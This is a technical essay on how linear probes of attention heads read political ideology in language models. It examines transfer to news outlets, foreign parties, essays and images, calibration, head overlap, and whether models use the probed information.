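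Linear probes trained separately on the four dimensions all distinguished left from right well. At the best layer, their accuracy averaged over the dimensions was between 91.8% and 96.5%, depending on the model. But a probe trained on a single left–right axis also did well on held-out statements from the same source. Its accuracy fell only on statements adapted from two political questionnaires, where the four separate probes remained accurate. The held-out test therefore didn't show that the single axis had mixed several things together.

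The directions gave another sign of mixing. In layer 8 of Llama-3-8B, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a similarity of 0.85 with the direction for civil authority, a right-wing one. A similarity of 1 means that two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are perpendicular. By layer 28, the similarity was −0.17. A probe on an early layer could therefore confuse concepts that are easy to tell apart in later layers.

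These similarities deserve some caution because the method used to compute them was the least accurate of the three Hu and colleagues tried, with average accuracy between 50% and 84% depending on the model. It takes the main line of variation among the differences between paired statements. Each dimension also has its own topics, such as taxes for the economic one and immigration for the diplomatic one, so some of the separation in later layers may come from vocabulary. Because GPT-4o wrote the statements from keywords like "equality" and "market", the probes may also partly detect its choice of words.

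This approach would be fairly easy to apply to attention heads. For each lawmaker, a researcher could collect party, state, chamber, gender and separate ratings of their votes on economic and social questions, then train a probe for each label on every head. DW-NOMINATE's second dimension, which the ideology studies left out, could be another label. A head that predicts party almost perfectly but can't predict any of the other labels among members of the same party is a party head, even if it scores high for ideology. If another head also predicts economic votes within each party but not social ones, "ideology" is too broad a name for what it carries.

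## Can a probe trained on one kind of prompt read other text?

When researchers cross-validate the ideology probes, the politicians in the test half are new to the probe, but the template, the year, the final token and the close link between party and ideology stay the same. A probe that relies on any of these can do as well on the test half as on the training half. A harder test applies the probe's coefficients, unchanged, to a different kind of text. Shortcuts that work only for US lawmakers no longer help there, so a high score is better evidence that the probe found something more general.

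*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier truth probes failed to generalise even to negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training data. The study therefore prioritises performance on new kinds of data.

### From lawmakers to news outlets

Kim and colleagues tested their ideology probes on the 400 most popular US news outlets rated by Ad Fontes Media. At this company, groups of at least three analysts, including one each from the left, centre and right, rate individual articles, and the company combines the ratings into a score for each outlet. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

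The prompt asked for "a statement from a news source in the United States", and the reply began "[OUTLET] reported that". The researchers trained nothing new. They averaged the predictions of the 32 heads that had best predicted lawmakers' scores, and computed the rank correlation with the outlets' ratings:

| Model | Lawmakers | News outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral | 0.864 | 0.764 |
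| Vicuna | 0.885 | 0.720 |

(An appendix to the paper gives 0.765 for Llama-2's outlets instead of 0.798, without explaining the difference.)

Chance can't explain these correlations. With 400 outlets, an uninformative predictor's correlation would typically be within about 0.05 of zero, and the researchers had chosen the heads, λ and K using only data on lawmakers, not outlets. Memorised DW-NOMINATE scores can't explain the correlations either, because news outlets don't have such scores.

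Vicuna has the best score for lawmakers and the worst for outlets, so a small advantage on held-out names is a poor predictor of which probe will transfer best. The same could be true of heads. Kim and colleagues report only the average over 32 heads, so a few of them may account for most of the transfer. Scoring each head separately on the outlets would show whether they do.

The correlations also don't require a fine ordering. A predictor that put every outlet in the correct half of the list but ordered each half at random would score 0.75, as in the calculation for two equal parties. Still, the probes probably do detect degrees of slant to some extent, because a perfect split is hard to achieve without a gap in the middle of the list. Congress has a wide gap between its parties, but the list of outlets probably doesn't have one.

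The probes could still be detecting an association with a party. News outlets don't belong to parties, but a model's training data will include many texts that mention Fox News alongside Republican politicians. A head that encoded "associated with Republicans" would score well on both lawmakers and outlets. Some outlets' names also reveal their politics, such as the magazine *The American Conservative*.

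Researchers could run the same probes on names that have partisan associations but no editorial line. US states would suit this test because election results supply the labels. If the probes ordered states as well as they order outlets, "partisan association" would describe what they read better than "political perspective" does. Removing outlets with political words in their names would test the simpler possibility that the probes rely on those words.

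### Parties in other countries

Kim and colleagues also applied Llama-2's probes to 411 political parties outside the United States, using the Manifesto Project's left–right scores as labels. The prompt asked for a statement by a lawmaker from the named party and country. The overall correlation fell to 0.531. Within individual countries, it was 0.920 for New Zealand, 0.916 for Australia, 0.883 for Canada and 0.845 for the United Kingdom, but weak or negative elsewhere.

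A single country's figure is unreliable because it rests on only a few parties. With six parties, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.45 in either direction. But chance probably doesn't explain why the four countries the researchers single out for strong results are mainly English-speaking, since a mostly English training set would contain more text about their politics.

The probe may again be relying on party names, since Britain and Canada both have a Conservative Party. In Australia, however, the Liberal Party is the main centre-right party. A probe that relied on the American meaning of "liberal" would place that party on the left, and the high Australian correlation suggests that this didn't happen.

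### Reading an essay token by token

The outlet and party prompts end in the token "that", as the lawmaker prompts do. Kim and colleagues also applied the probes to every token of essays that the models wrote on subjects such as immigration and abortion. They coloured each token blue if the probe predicted liberal and red if it predicted conservative.

In essays written by Mistral, a probe on head 1 of layer 16 gave liberal readings for a passage about the benefits of immigration and conservative readings for one about the problems it can cause. The researchers describe these results as qualitative and leave a systematic evaluation for later work. The examples are suggestive, but readers who already know which words sound liberal can easily find a pattern in coloured text.

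The method also applies the probe well outside its training conditions, which the colours don't show. The probe was trained only on activations at the token "that", near the start of a reply, so its training never required separating a change in ideology from a change of word. In an essay, the word, the grammar and the distance from the start all change from token to token, and any of these changes can move the activation along the probe's direction.

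Mistral's immigration essay presents both sides of the debate, so even if the probe's readings are reliable, the colours may track the view that a sentence describes rather than one the model has adopted. A useful test would be an essay in which a liberal author quotes a conservative claim to reject it. If the quotation turned red even though the essay argued against it, the probe would be tracking the content of each passage.

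A researcher could avoid much of the position problem by recreating the training conditions. They could add a fixed phrase, such as "The author of this text said that", after each paragraph and read the probe only at the final "that". The last word would then be the same for every paragraph, and the head could still attend to all the text before it.

### Where is zero?

It is tempting to treat a reading above zero as conservative and one below zero as liberal. Kim and colleagues had each model write 90 essays on nine political topics without asking for any particular viewpoint, and recorded the token-level readings of the 96 best heads:

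| Model | Average reading | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.054 | 0.349 |
| Mistral | 0.143 | 0.649 |
| Vicuna | 0.048 | 0.356 |

All three averages are slightly on the conservative side of zero. But in a separate experiment, where the models wrote statements about the same topics, GPT-4o rated the statements written without steering as liberal on average.

That conclusion depends on the direction of the rating scale, which the paper describes inconsistently. In the instructions to GPT-4o, 1 means strongly conservative and 7 strongly liberal, but in the diagram of the procedure, 1 means liberal and 7 conservative. The results make sense only on the diagram's scale, because the average ratings rise as the researchers steer the models in the conservative direction, and the printed examples do become more conservative. An unsteered statement by Llama-2 also calls same-sex marriage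 "a fundamental human right". The researchers presumably reversed GPT-4o's numbers before plotting them, so an average below 4 means liberal.

The probes and the ratings don't directly contradict each other, because the prompts were different. The essay prompts asked for things like an overview or a summary of a debate, which encourages balance. The statement prompts had the model continue from "Regarding [ISSUE], I believe that", which calls for an opinion. The same model could write balanced essays and liberal statements.

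But the essay averages are also too close to zero to mean much, because a probe's zero point can move when the kind of text changes. To see why, split a head activation into two parts, x = c + z. Here c is the part common to all prompts of one kind, and z is the part that depends on the politics. The probe's reading is then

θ · x = θ · c + θ · z

In the lawmaker prompts, θ · c is the same for every lawmaker, and fitting adjusts θ so that the predictions have about the right average. In an essay, the common part is some other vector c′, and nothing in training controls θ · c′.

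Suppose that θ · z is -0.2 for a liberal text and 0.2 for a conservative one. If θ · c is 0.05, the readings are -0.15 and 0.25, on the expected sides of zero. If the common part c changes so that θ · c is 0.30, the readings become 0.10 and 0.50. Both texts now look conservative, although their order and the gap of 0.4 between them are unchanged.

A shift like this doesn't affect rank correlation, so the outlet test could succeed even if the predicted levels were wrong. The published plots suggest they were wrong. The outlets' ratings are on a scale from -1 to 1, but the axes for the predictions run only from about -0.2 to 0.6 in Mistral and -0.2 to 0.4 in Vicuna. The predictions appear to be squeezed together and shifted to the right.

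The midpoint between the party averages given earlier for a recent Congress is about 0.07, so zero isn't a natural centre for lawmakers either. Relative to that midpoint, the average readings for Llama-2 and Vicuna are very slightly liberal. They are also close to the average lawmaker's score, which is what a probe would predict if it had detected nothing.

The spread of the readings has a similar problem. Kim and colleagues interpret Mistral's larger standard deviation as about twice the diversity of perspectives. But if Mistral's readings follow a bell curve, about 13% of them fall outside the range of possible DW-NOMINATE scores, which is -1 to 1. The larger standard deviation may only mean that Mistral's activations vary more from word to word along the probes' directions.

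To measure absolute slant, a researcher must calibrate the probe on texts of the same kind whose slant is known. Subtracting the average reading of neutral essays would correct the zero point, and comparing essays that people rate as clearly liberal or clearly conservative would correct the scale. Without calibration, it is safer to compare two texts of the same kind, written for the same prompt, than to interpret either reading alone.

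### Changed wording and format

Other recent studies have found that transfer depends on superficial features of the text as well as on the concept. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used XSTest to train probes to distinguish harmful requests from safe ones. XSTest deliberately uses alarming words in both classes, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

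Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that saw only the words or characters of each prompt. On unseen types of XSTest prompts, the probes' AUC was higher by 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model. On prompts from other sources, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of a set of requests that sounded harmful but were benign. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect whether a prompt appears harmful.

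Tests of ideology probes on new text need the same kind of baseline. If a classifier that counts words such as "freedom" and "justice" ranks political essays as accurately as the probe, the essays provide little evidence that the head encodes anything beyond vocabulary.

A change in formatting alone can lower a probe's accuracy. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trained linear probes to decode an artificial disturbance injected into a network's activations. In networks with random weights, the probes' accuracy on new numbered text was between 20.6% and 28.9%. Removing the numbering from the same text lowered accuracy to between 11.1% and 12.2%.

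The paper also notes that a failed transfer doesn't prove that the information is missing. The new activations may contain it along another direction, so the researcher has to train a new probe on the new text to check. A successful transfer does show that the old direction still carries something useful.

### When the direction reverses

A change of context can shift a probe's zero point, which leaves the order of its readings intact, but it can also reverse that order. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this in the residual stream of Google's Gemma 3 27B, rather than in single heads.

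The researchers took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and presented each with both possible answers. They trained a logistic probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to predict whether the answer was factual. To see how well the probe separated right from wrong answers, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(question, true answer) − φ(question, false answer)]

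where φ is the probe's output before it becomes a probability. Anything that raises both outputs equally cancels out, so a changed zero point can't affect the margin. A negative margin means that the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall.

The margin was clearly positive when the question stood alone. It turned negative after an instruction that it was "opposite day" and that the model should give the opposite of each real answer, followed by two worked examples. A probe for ethics reversed in the same way. The model's accuracy on general factual questions also dropped, from 99.0% to 11.8%. The "factuality" probe was apparently detecting something closer to "the answer called for here", which is normally the true answer.

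One remedy is to train on more varied data. Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the training set, and the resulting probe worked with or without the opposite-day instruction. They then tested it during longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In another, it made claims about the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god.

The probe still worked on general factual questions, but its margin reversed on questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras also fell, from 77.8% before the conversation to 0% after it, while its accuracy on general questions was still 95%. The probe's failure would not have shown up in a test that used only general questions.

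Replaying a prepared script caused much the same reversal, so the model didn't need to have written its side of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects changed the readings much less. Lampinen and colleagues think that the model's representations change with the role it is playing, and that this needn't mean its underlying knowledge or beliefs have changed.

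The experiments covered only a few conversations and did not identify the mechanism. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, perhaps because the smallest model makes less use of context. The 7-billion-parameter models in the ideology work might therefore be less affected than larger ones, but that would need testing. Activation probes also perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

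A single sentence can change a probe's reading, and assigning the model a political role does so easily. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements, using Llama-3.1-8B with no special instructions. They then told the model to respond as "an American liberal Democrat" or "an American conservative Republican" and applied the same probes to controversial claims.

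For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the linear probe's median probability of "true" was 86% without a role, 98% in the liberal role and well below 50% in the conservative role. The role had an even clearer effect on moral questions. Across three kinds of probe, the median probability that a conservative stance was "acceptable" ranged from 3% to 21% in the liberal role and from 67% to 97% in the conservative role. Accuracy on uncontroversial statements mostly stayed high, as in the work on conversations.

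The meaning of the liberal–conservative direction also changed with the role. Kozlowski and colleagues placed 9,493 common words on a liberal–conservative axis and a good–bad axis, rebuilding both axes for each role. Without a role, words' positions on the two axes were almost uncorrelated (0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" in the liberal role (0.75), as did words nearer "conservative" in the conservative role (0.79).

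This matters for the ideology probes because their prompt, "Generate a statement by [NAME]", also assigns a role. The probes were trained on hundreds of such roles on both sides, which should make them less dependent on any one role. But their readings may describe the speaker the model is imitating more than the text itself. A researcher could separate the two by giving the model identical essays under liberal and conservative instructions. If a probe measures the slant of the text, its readings for each essay should be roughly the same under both instructions.

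### From text to images

Zhang tested the largest change of input, from text to images, using Qwen3-VL, which accepts both. The model divides an image into patches and converts them into tokens that pass through the same layers as text. Zhang trained ideology probes on the usual lawmaker prompts, then applied them to the image tokens while the model processed a request to describe the image in one sentence. Zhang then averaged the probe outputs over the best heads and all the image tokens to get one score per image.

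The scores for 550 official portraits of members of the 116th Congress had a correlation of 0.54 with the members' DW-NOMINATE scores. Zhang also collected 1,367 images that members had posted on Twitter, including rallies, graphics and memes. The average score of each member's images had a correlation of 0.58 with DW-NOMINATE. These are Pearson correlations, which depend on the distances between scores as well as their order, so they aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations for news outlets.

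The probe was fitted at the word "that", so its ability to predict anything from patches of a photograph is remarkable. However, the portraits show the same politicians whose names it was trained on, and Zhang acknowledges that the model may recognise some of their faces. If it does, a portrait could bring up the same information as the name, and the test would partly repeat the training examples in another form. Training on the names of half the politicians and testing on portraits of the other half would remove this overlap.

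Something other than recognition could also explain the correlation of 0.54. Party accounts for about 90% of the variance in DW-NOMINATE, so its Pearson correlation with DW-NOMINATE is about 0.95. An image score that had a correlation of only 0.57 with party, and contained no other information about ideology, would therefore reach 0.54. Differences between the parties in members' gender, ethnic background or dress might account for much of that correlation. The Twitter images could also contain slogans, logos or other text. Portraits of little-known local politicians would be a better test, particularly if the researcher compared people of the same gender and ethnic background.

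Zhang finally applied the probes to 25,000 general photographs from Unsplash. Dense cities, diverse crowds and Pride symbols tended to get liberal scores, while cattle, cowboys and petrol stations tended to get conservative ones. These photographs have no true ideology scores, and Zhang presents the exercise as exploratory. The pattern is consistent with a direction that follows cultural associations with the two parties, and those associations would also help to order news outlets. At least some of what the probes pick up must be broader than political opinion, because a photograph of cattle doesn't express one.

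## Why do so many heads predict the same thing, and what does rank say about a head's role?

Most heads in Llama-2's middle layers predict lawmakers' ideology almost as well as the best one. Ranking heads by R² shows only how well a probe on each head predicts ideology, though Zhang describes the step as "identifying the top-k heads most responsible for managing political ideology within the model". A head can score highly because it passes on information that earlier layers computed, or because almost any sample of the residual stream would contain that information, and a head with a low score can still affect the model's output.

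### Moving a concept without computing it

A head activation is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a linear probe's reading of the activation is the same weighted sum of its readings of the value vectors:

θ · x = a₁(θ · v₁) + a₂(θ · v₂) + … + aₙ(θ · vₙ)

Suppose that one head, at the final token "that", puts a weight of 0.8 on the last token of the surname and 0.2 on the first token of the prompt. The first token comes before the name, so its value vector is the same for every politician. With made-up readings for two senators:

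| Token | Attention weight | Reading for Elizabeth Warren | Reading for Rand Paul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of surname | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| First token of prompt | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Whole head | | −0.46 | 0.58 |

The head applies the same computation to both prompts, so the whole difference between −0.46 and 0.58 comes from the value vectors at the surname. Each value vector is the residual stream at the surname multiplied by a fixed matrix, ignoring the rescaling from layer normalisation. A linear probe on that stream could therefore have produced −0.6 and 0.7 before the head ran. Earlier layers had already encoded the senators' politics at the surname in a form a linear probe could read, and the head moved that information to "that".

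A different head could get the same kind of score by another route. Suppose it divides its attention between "Generate" and "by", and the probe's readings for these two tokens are always −0.5 and 0.5. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for Warren, the head's reading is −0.4. If they are 0.2 and 0.8 for Paul, it is 0.3. Both tokens come before the name, so their keys and value vectors contain nothing about either senator. The readings differ only because the attention weights differ, and the weights differ only because of the query, which is computed from the stream at "that". Information about the senator must already have reached "that", and the head has turned it into a new form.

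The formula can distinguish these two heads even though the ranking can't. A researcher could recompute each reading with the attention weights replaced by their averages over all politicians, matching tokens by their role in the prompt because names differ in length. If the rank correlation stayed near 0.85, the head would be forwarding stored information. If it fell sharply, the prediction would depend on how the head's attention weights vary between politicians. A study that saves only the final activations can't run this test, because it requires the attention weights and value vectors for every token.

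Popovič and Färber split their probe's evidence by token in much this way. For the relation "crosses", the most influential tokens included "crosses" itself but also "bridge", which often appears with the relation without stating it. Probes trained only on the parts of the heads' outputs that came from the last token of the first name in the sentence were much less accurate than probes trained on the full outputs. So for relations, at least, the information in the heads' outputs doesn't all come from one name. Popovič and Färber caution that this breakdown explains the probe's decision, not the model's computation.

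Some heads do forward the stored meaning of a name. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for them without probes in four models, including the base version of Llama-2-7B. Each prompt contained a string of random tokens, a multi-token name or term, and then the same random string again, so that the model would predict the name next. Their diagram uses "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from just before the name was due to reappear and patched it into a prompt whose first half had been scrambled. If this made the model more likely to produce "ax" after being given "w", the head had probably carried the whole word, not just its next token.

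The heads that did this best were mostly in early to middle layers and tended to attend to the last token of the name, where models usually store information about what is named. Ablating these heads made the model worse at translating words and giving synonyms, but it could still copy nonsense.

Such a head would bring a politician's ideology to the final token along with their home state, profession and anything else stored with the name. It would rank highly for ideology, and it should rank highly for home state too. Because Llama-2's chat version was trained from the same base model, researchers could compare the heads that Feucht and colleagues found with the top heads for ideology one by one. (The two papers appear to count layers and heads from different starting numbers.)

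### Would any 128 numbers do?

A head's value matrix reduces a token's residual stream from 4,096 numbers to 128. Training may have shaped the matrix to keep information about ideology, but that information could also remain by accident.

How much information a random matrix preserves depends on how the streams differ from one politician to the next. Suppose all the differences between the 552 streams lay along 50 directions. A random matrix would turn each stream into 128 random weighted sums, giving 128 equations in 50 unknowns. Almost any such matrix would therefore preserve everything about those 50 directions, and a linear probe could recover ideology from the 128 numbers as well as from the original 4,096, apart from the effect of the ridge penalty.

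At the other extreme, suppose the streams varied equally in all 4,096 directions. A random projection would then keep, on average, 1/32 of the squared distance between the two parties' averages, while the spread in each remaining direction would stay the same. The gap between the parties, measured in standard deviations, would shrink by a factor of √32, or about 5.7.

At layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, Tam found a gap of 1.94 standard deviations between Republican and Democratic tweets along the probe's direction. An accidental projection would shrink that gap by a factor of 5.7, to 0.34, and lose nearly all the information about party, since a gap of 0.34 corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60.

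But another of Tam's results shows that the streams don't vary equally in all directions. If they did, the line between the two parties' averages would be the best direction for separating them, but its AUC was 0.715, compared with 0.945 for the trained probe. The lawmaker prompts probably vary along fewer directions than tweets do, since only the name changes, so accidental survival is more plausible for them.

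The direct test is to compare real heads with artificial ones. For each real head, a researcher would keep the attention weights and replace the value matrix with a random one of the same size. They would then need to rescale the artificial activations to match the real ones, because the effect of λ depends on scale, before fitting the usual probe. Since the top-ranked head in a layer is the best of 32, the fair comparison is with the best of 32 artificial heads.

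If a real head scored 0.85 and the best artificial one 0.83, the real head's value matrix would explain little of its score. If the artificial heads reached only 0.5, the real value matrix would be preserving information related to ideology that most projections lose. That still wouldn't show that the matrix specialised in ideology, because it might preferentially preserve information about people in general.

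A second baseline is a probe on the whole stream entering the head's layer. This means fitting 4,096 coefficients to 276 politicians, so λ needs to be chosen again, using only the training half. The computation is still small, because the ridge solution can be rewritten as

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

which requires solving 276 equations instead of 4,096.

Probing the stream at both the final token and the last token of the name would help to place the head in the flow of information:

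| Stream at the name | Stream at the final token | Head | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | High | The head brought the information from the name |
| High | High | High | The information had already arrived, and the head may add nothing |
| Low | Low | High | The head combined pieces from several tokens, or its attention weights created the pattern |

These explanations are likely but not certain. In the first row, the head could have read the information from a comma after the name, where another head had written it. A whole-stream probe can also score low when the information is present, because 276 examples are too few to find the right direction in 4,096 dimensions.

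In Tam's probes, party was easy to read from layer 14 onward, and the directions fitted on different folds there were nearly the same, with cosine similarities near or above 0.90. Every head in the later half of that model therefore had access to this information. Kim and colleagues don't report a random-projection or whole-stream baseline in their main text, and Nourji reports neither, so we don't know how much better their top heads do than artificial ones.

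### How much heads overlap

If many heads hold the same information, they should also make similar mistakes. The ideology results suggest that they do. The best head in Llama-2 had an R² of 0.821, leaving about 18% of the variance in the scores as error. If all of the top 32 heads were that accurate and made independent errors, averaging their predictions would divide the error by 32, to less than 1%, and the rank correlation would be close to 1 instead of the observed 0.870.

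*Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measured overlap between heads more directly, without reference to any concept. The researchers ran 150 passages of web text through several models and recorded each head's query, key and value vectors at about 30,000 tokens. They then tried to rebuild one head's vectors as a linear function of another's. For the keys in Llama-3.1-8B, the median R² was between 0.50 and 0.57 (the paper gives both figures). The average R² was 0.71 when they used the three most useful other heads and 0.76 when they used five.

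Models acquire this overlap in training. In a version of Llama-3.1 with random weights, the average R² between pairs of heads was below 0.05. The researchers also studied OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published versions from many stages of training. At first, most heads' best predictors were in other layers, but after 50,000 to 100,000 training steps they were more often in the same layer.

A head's activation is computed from these vectors. Two heads with interchangeable keys can still produce different activations, because their queries determine where they attend and their value vectors determine what information they retrieve. The values also overlap less than the keys. The researchers found that the number of directions the heads in a layer read in common grew steeply during training for keys but stayed near zero for values. When they replaced half of the value vectors in Llama-3.1 with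 rebuilt ones, its average score on a set of maths tests fell by 4.30 percentage points, compared with 1.97 when they did the same with keys.

Heads whose value matrices read from separate directions can all contain ideology if earlier layers have written it into the stream along many directions, or if it correlates with other facts stored along those directions. For example, one head might pick up a senator's party and another their state and religion, and probes on both would predict DW-NOMINATE.

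To test whether two top heads are duplicates, a researcher could fit a regression on only the training politicians to predict one head's activations from the other's, then subtract the predictions from the actual activations. If a new probe couldn't predict ideology from what remained, the first head would add no information about ideology beyond what the second provides. With 128 numbers per head and 276 politicians, the regression would need its own penalty to avoid overfitting. Repeating the test for all the top heads would probably sort them into a few groups of duplicates, which would be more informative than the order of heads whose scores differ by 0.002.

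Concepts may differ in how widely heads share them. Popovič and Färber ranked heads by their contribution to the probe's decision and counted how many each relation needed to reach 95% of the total. Relations that needed fewer heads had higher precision, so wide distribution isn't always a sign that the model encodes something strongly.

### Heads that share value vectors

In many newer models, some of the overlap comes from the architecture. These models use grouped-query attention, which saves memory during text generation by having several heads share one set of keys and values while keeping separate queries. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so each set serves four heads. In Qwen-2.5-7B, each set serves seven. Llama-2-7B doesn't use grouped-query attention, so something else must explain why so many of its heads do about equally well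 at the top of the ranking.

Consider two heads in one group. Suppose that the first puts a weight of 0.8 on the last token of the surname and the second puts 0.6 there, and that both spend the rest on tokens before the name. If v is the shared value vector at the surname, their activations are

x₁ = 0.8v + c₁ and x₂ = 0.6v + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the same for every politician. Apart from the constants and a difference in scale, the two activations are identical. Their probes will put the politicians in almost the same order, and the heads will be neighbours in the ranking. Four of Llama-3.1's top ten heads could in principle be four copies of one value vector.

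However, the heads can affect the model differently because each has its own output matrix. The layer adds W₁x₁ and W₂x₂ to the residual stream, and these vectors can point in unrelated directions. One head might write a senator's politics in a form that later layers can use, while the other's output matrix might map the direction that the probe used almost to zero. The probe reads the activations before the output matrices are applied, so it gives both heads the same score.

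Researchers who rank heads in such models should therefore say which group each head belongs to. Llama-3.1's 1,024 heads share only 256 sets of value vectors, so counting each head as separate evidence is especially misleading.

### When a low-ranked head matters

The head map describes what each head's activation contains at one token, so it can miss a head that contributes earlier in the prompt. A model needs to combine "Rand" and "Paul" before it can recall much about the senator, so a head that moves information from the first name to the surname contributes to everything that follows. The same head might attend to nothing relevant at "that", several tokens later, and rank near the bottom.

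The passage about Zambia that Luger and colleagues studied contains such a chain. An earlier head copied information about Zambia to the word "a" for a later head to use, and a researcher probing only the final token could easily miss that earlier head. Making a separate head map for each token from the name onward would help to find such heads, but the extra maps would also make it more likely that some head scores high by chance.

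A head's attention pattern can also depend on a concept that its activation hardly contains. The later head in that chain compares places. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and claimed that all were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head's attention from the country's name was stronger to the foreign city than to any of the others.

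The researchers explained this using the head's queries and keys. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities were slightly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. After the head applied its query and key matrices, the similarity was −0.47, while for cities in other countries it was about zero. The head therefore gives low attention scores to a country's own cities, which leaves more of the attention for the foreign city.

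To do this, the head needs information about which country the sentence names, but its activation is mainly the value vector of a city somewhere else. A probe trained to predict the named country from that activation could do badly, and the head would then rank low for a concept its behaviour depends on. For political ideology, a similar head might compare a speaker's party with the position in a quotation and attend to whatever didn't fit. Probing the queries and keys as well as the activations would be more likely to detect such heads.

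### Do two similar maps mean that the same heads do the work?

Besides comparing the head maps for the four Congresses, Nourji computed the same rank correlation for several other pairs of maps:

| Maps compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| 116th Congress and earlier Congresses | 0.95 to 0.99 |
| 116th Congress and European Parliament | 0.85 to 0.92 |
| Political prompts and name-only control | 0.48 to 0.62 |
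| Shuffled labels | Below 0.25 |

The figures for the 116th Congress and the European Parliament were 0.85 in Llama-2, 0.92 in Llama-3.1 and 0.88 in Qwen-2.5. Nourji concludes that the models use a partly shared structure for political ideology in the two systems.

Depth alone could produce correlations this high. Suppose that a model's layers form three equal bands, with poor, middling and good scores, and that two maps agree on which band is which but put the heads within each band in completely unrelated orders. If the heads' ranks run from 0 to 1, each band covers a third of the range and has a ninth of the total variance. The other eight-ninths lie between the bands, where the maps agree, so their correlation is

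ρ = 1 − 1/3² = 0.89

With two bands it would be 0.75, and with four it would be 0.94. The maps could therefore reach 0.85 to 0.92 even if, within each third of the model, a head's score in one map were unrelated to its score in the other. Real maps have this kind of broad pattern, with low scores in the early layers and high scores in the middle.

The shuffled-label comparison can't rule this out. With random labels, heads at every depth score close to zero, which removes both the broad pattern across depth and any agreement about individual heads. The low correlation shows that the real maps reflect something about the labels, but that might be only the pattern across depth.

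The name-only control is more informative because it keeps the real labels. But its prompt also differs in ways unrelated to politics, so information about the politician may reach the final token at different layers. This would lower the correlation even if the political wording made no difference. The prompts for the two legislatures, by contrast, are almost identical and end in the same words.

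A better test would compare heads only with others in the same layer. For each of Llama-2's 32 layers, the researcher would compute the rank correlation between the two maps over that layer's 32 heads, then average the results. If the maps were unrelated, the correlation for a single layer would typically fall within about 0.18 of zero, and the average over 32 layers within about 0.03. Even an average of 0.2 would suggest that the maps agree about individual heads. Because neighbouring layers aren't fully independent, the researcher should check the result by shuffling the heads within each layer, keeping together any that share value vectors.

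The average within-layer correlation will be lower than the overall correlation even when the maps agree, because heads in the same layer differ less, so noise matters more. The within-layer correlation between the maps for the 116th Congress and an earlier one would give a realistic upper limit for this average. Nourji's saved maps contain the data for both calculations.

A high correlation within layers would show that the same heads are predictive for American and European politicians, but not that the model uses the same representation of ideology for both. Those heads may just carry information about names. A researcher could test this by using the same template for famous athletes and training probes to predict each athlete's year of birth. If the resulting map of head scores agreed with the map for Congress as well as the European map does, the agreement wouldn't be specific to politics.

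### Narrow prompts and ordinary text

All these maps come from prompts that are nearly the same except for the name. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that shows how a head behaves on a broad sample of text, and found that this behavior rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

Researchers had identified the early-layer head with three unrelated functions as helping to track line length, but its other two functions showed up only on ordinary text. Even then, the description was incomplete. The head appeared to link the two parts of any year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tested each year, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

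Another head had been labelled an "answer selection" head because of its role in multiple-choice questions. Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions in the ordinary passages where it was most active. It also helped with tasks such as classifying the sentiment of a text and following a dialogue between two speakers. They think its one general function is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and couldn't state the function precisely enough to test it on the rest.

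A top-ranked head for ideology might have a political function and several others, or it might have one general function that includes politics, such as recalling what the model knows about whoever is about to speak. The prompts about lawmakers can't distinguish the two, because each names a politician who is about to speak. Passages from novels, recipes and computer code in which the head is most active would better show what it usually does, as would passages about politics in which it is inactive.

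## Does the model use what the probe reads?

In Nourji's name-only control, probes could predict politicians' ideology even though the model only had to reverse the letters of their names. A probe would give the same kind of score if the model were about to use ideology in a political statement. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

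### Erasing what the probe reads

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing, which tests whether a model uses the information a probe reads. The researcher trains a probe, erases that information from the activations, and runs the rest of the model on the altered activations. If the model does its task as well as before, it probably didn't need the erased information. Quirke cites this work for the point that probes can recover information a model doesn't use.

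Erasing a single direction is simple. If u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the altered activation is

x′ = x − (u · x)u

For example, if an activation has only two numbers, x = (1, 2), and u = (0.6, 0.8), the probe's reading is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2. Subtracting 2.2u from x gives x′ = (1 − 1.32, 2 − 1.76) = (−0.32, 0.24), whose reading is −0.192 + 0.192 = 0. The same procedure gives every other prompt a reading of 0, so this probe can no longer distinguish the prompts.

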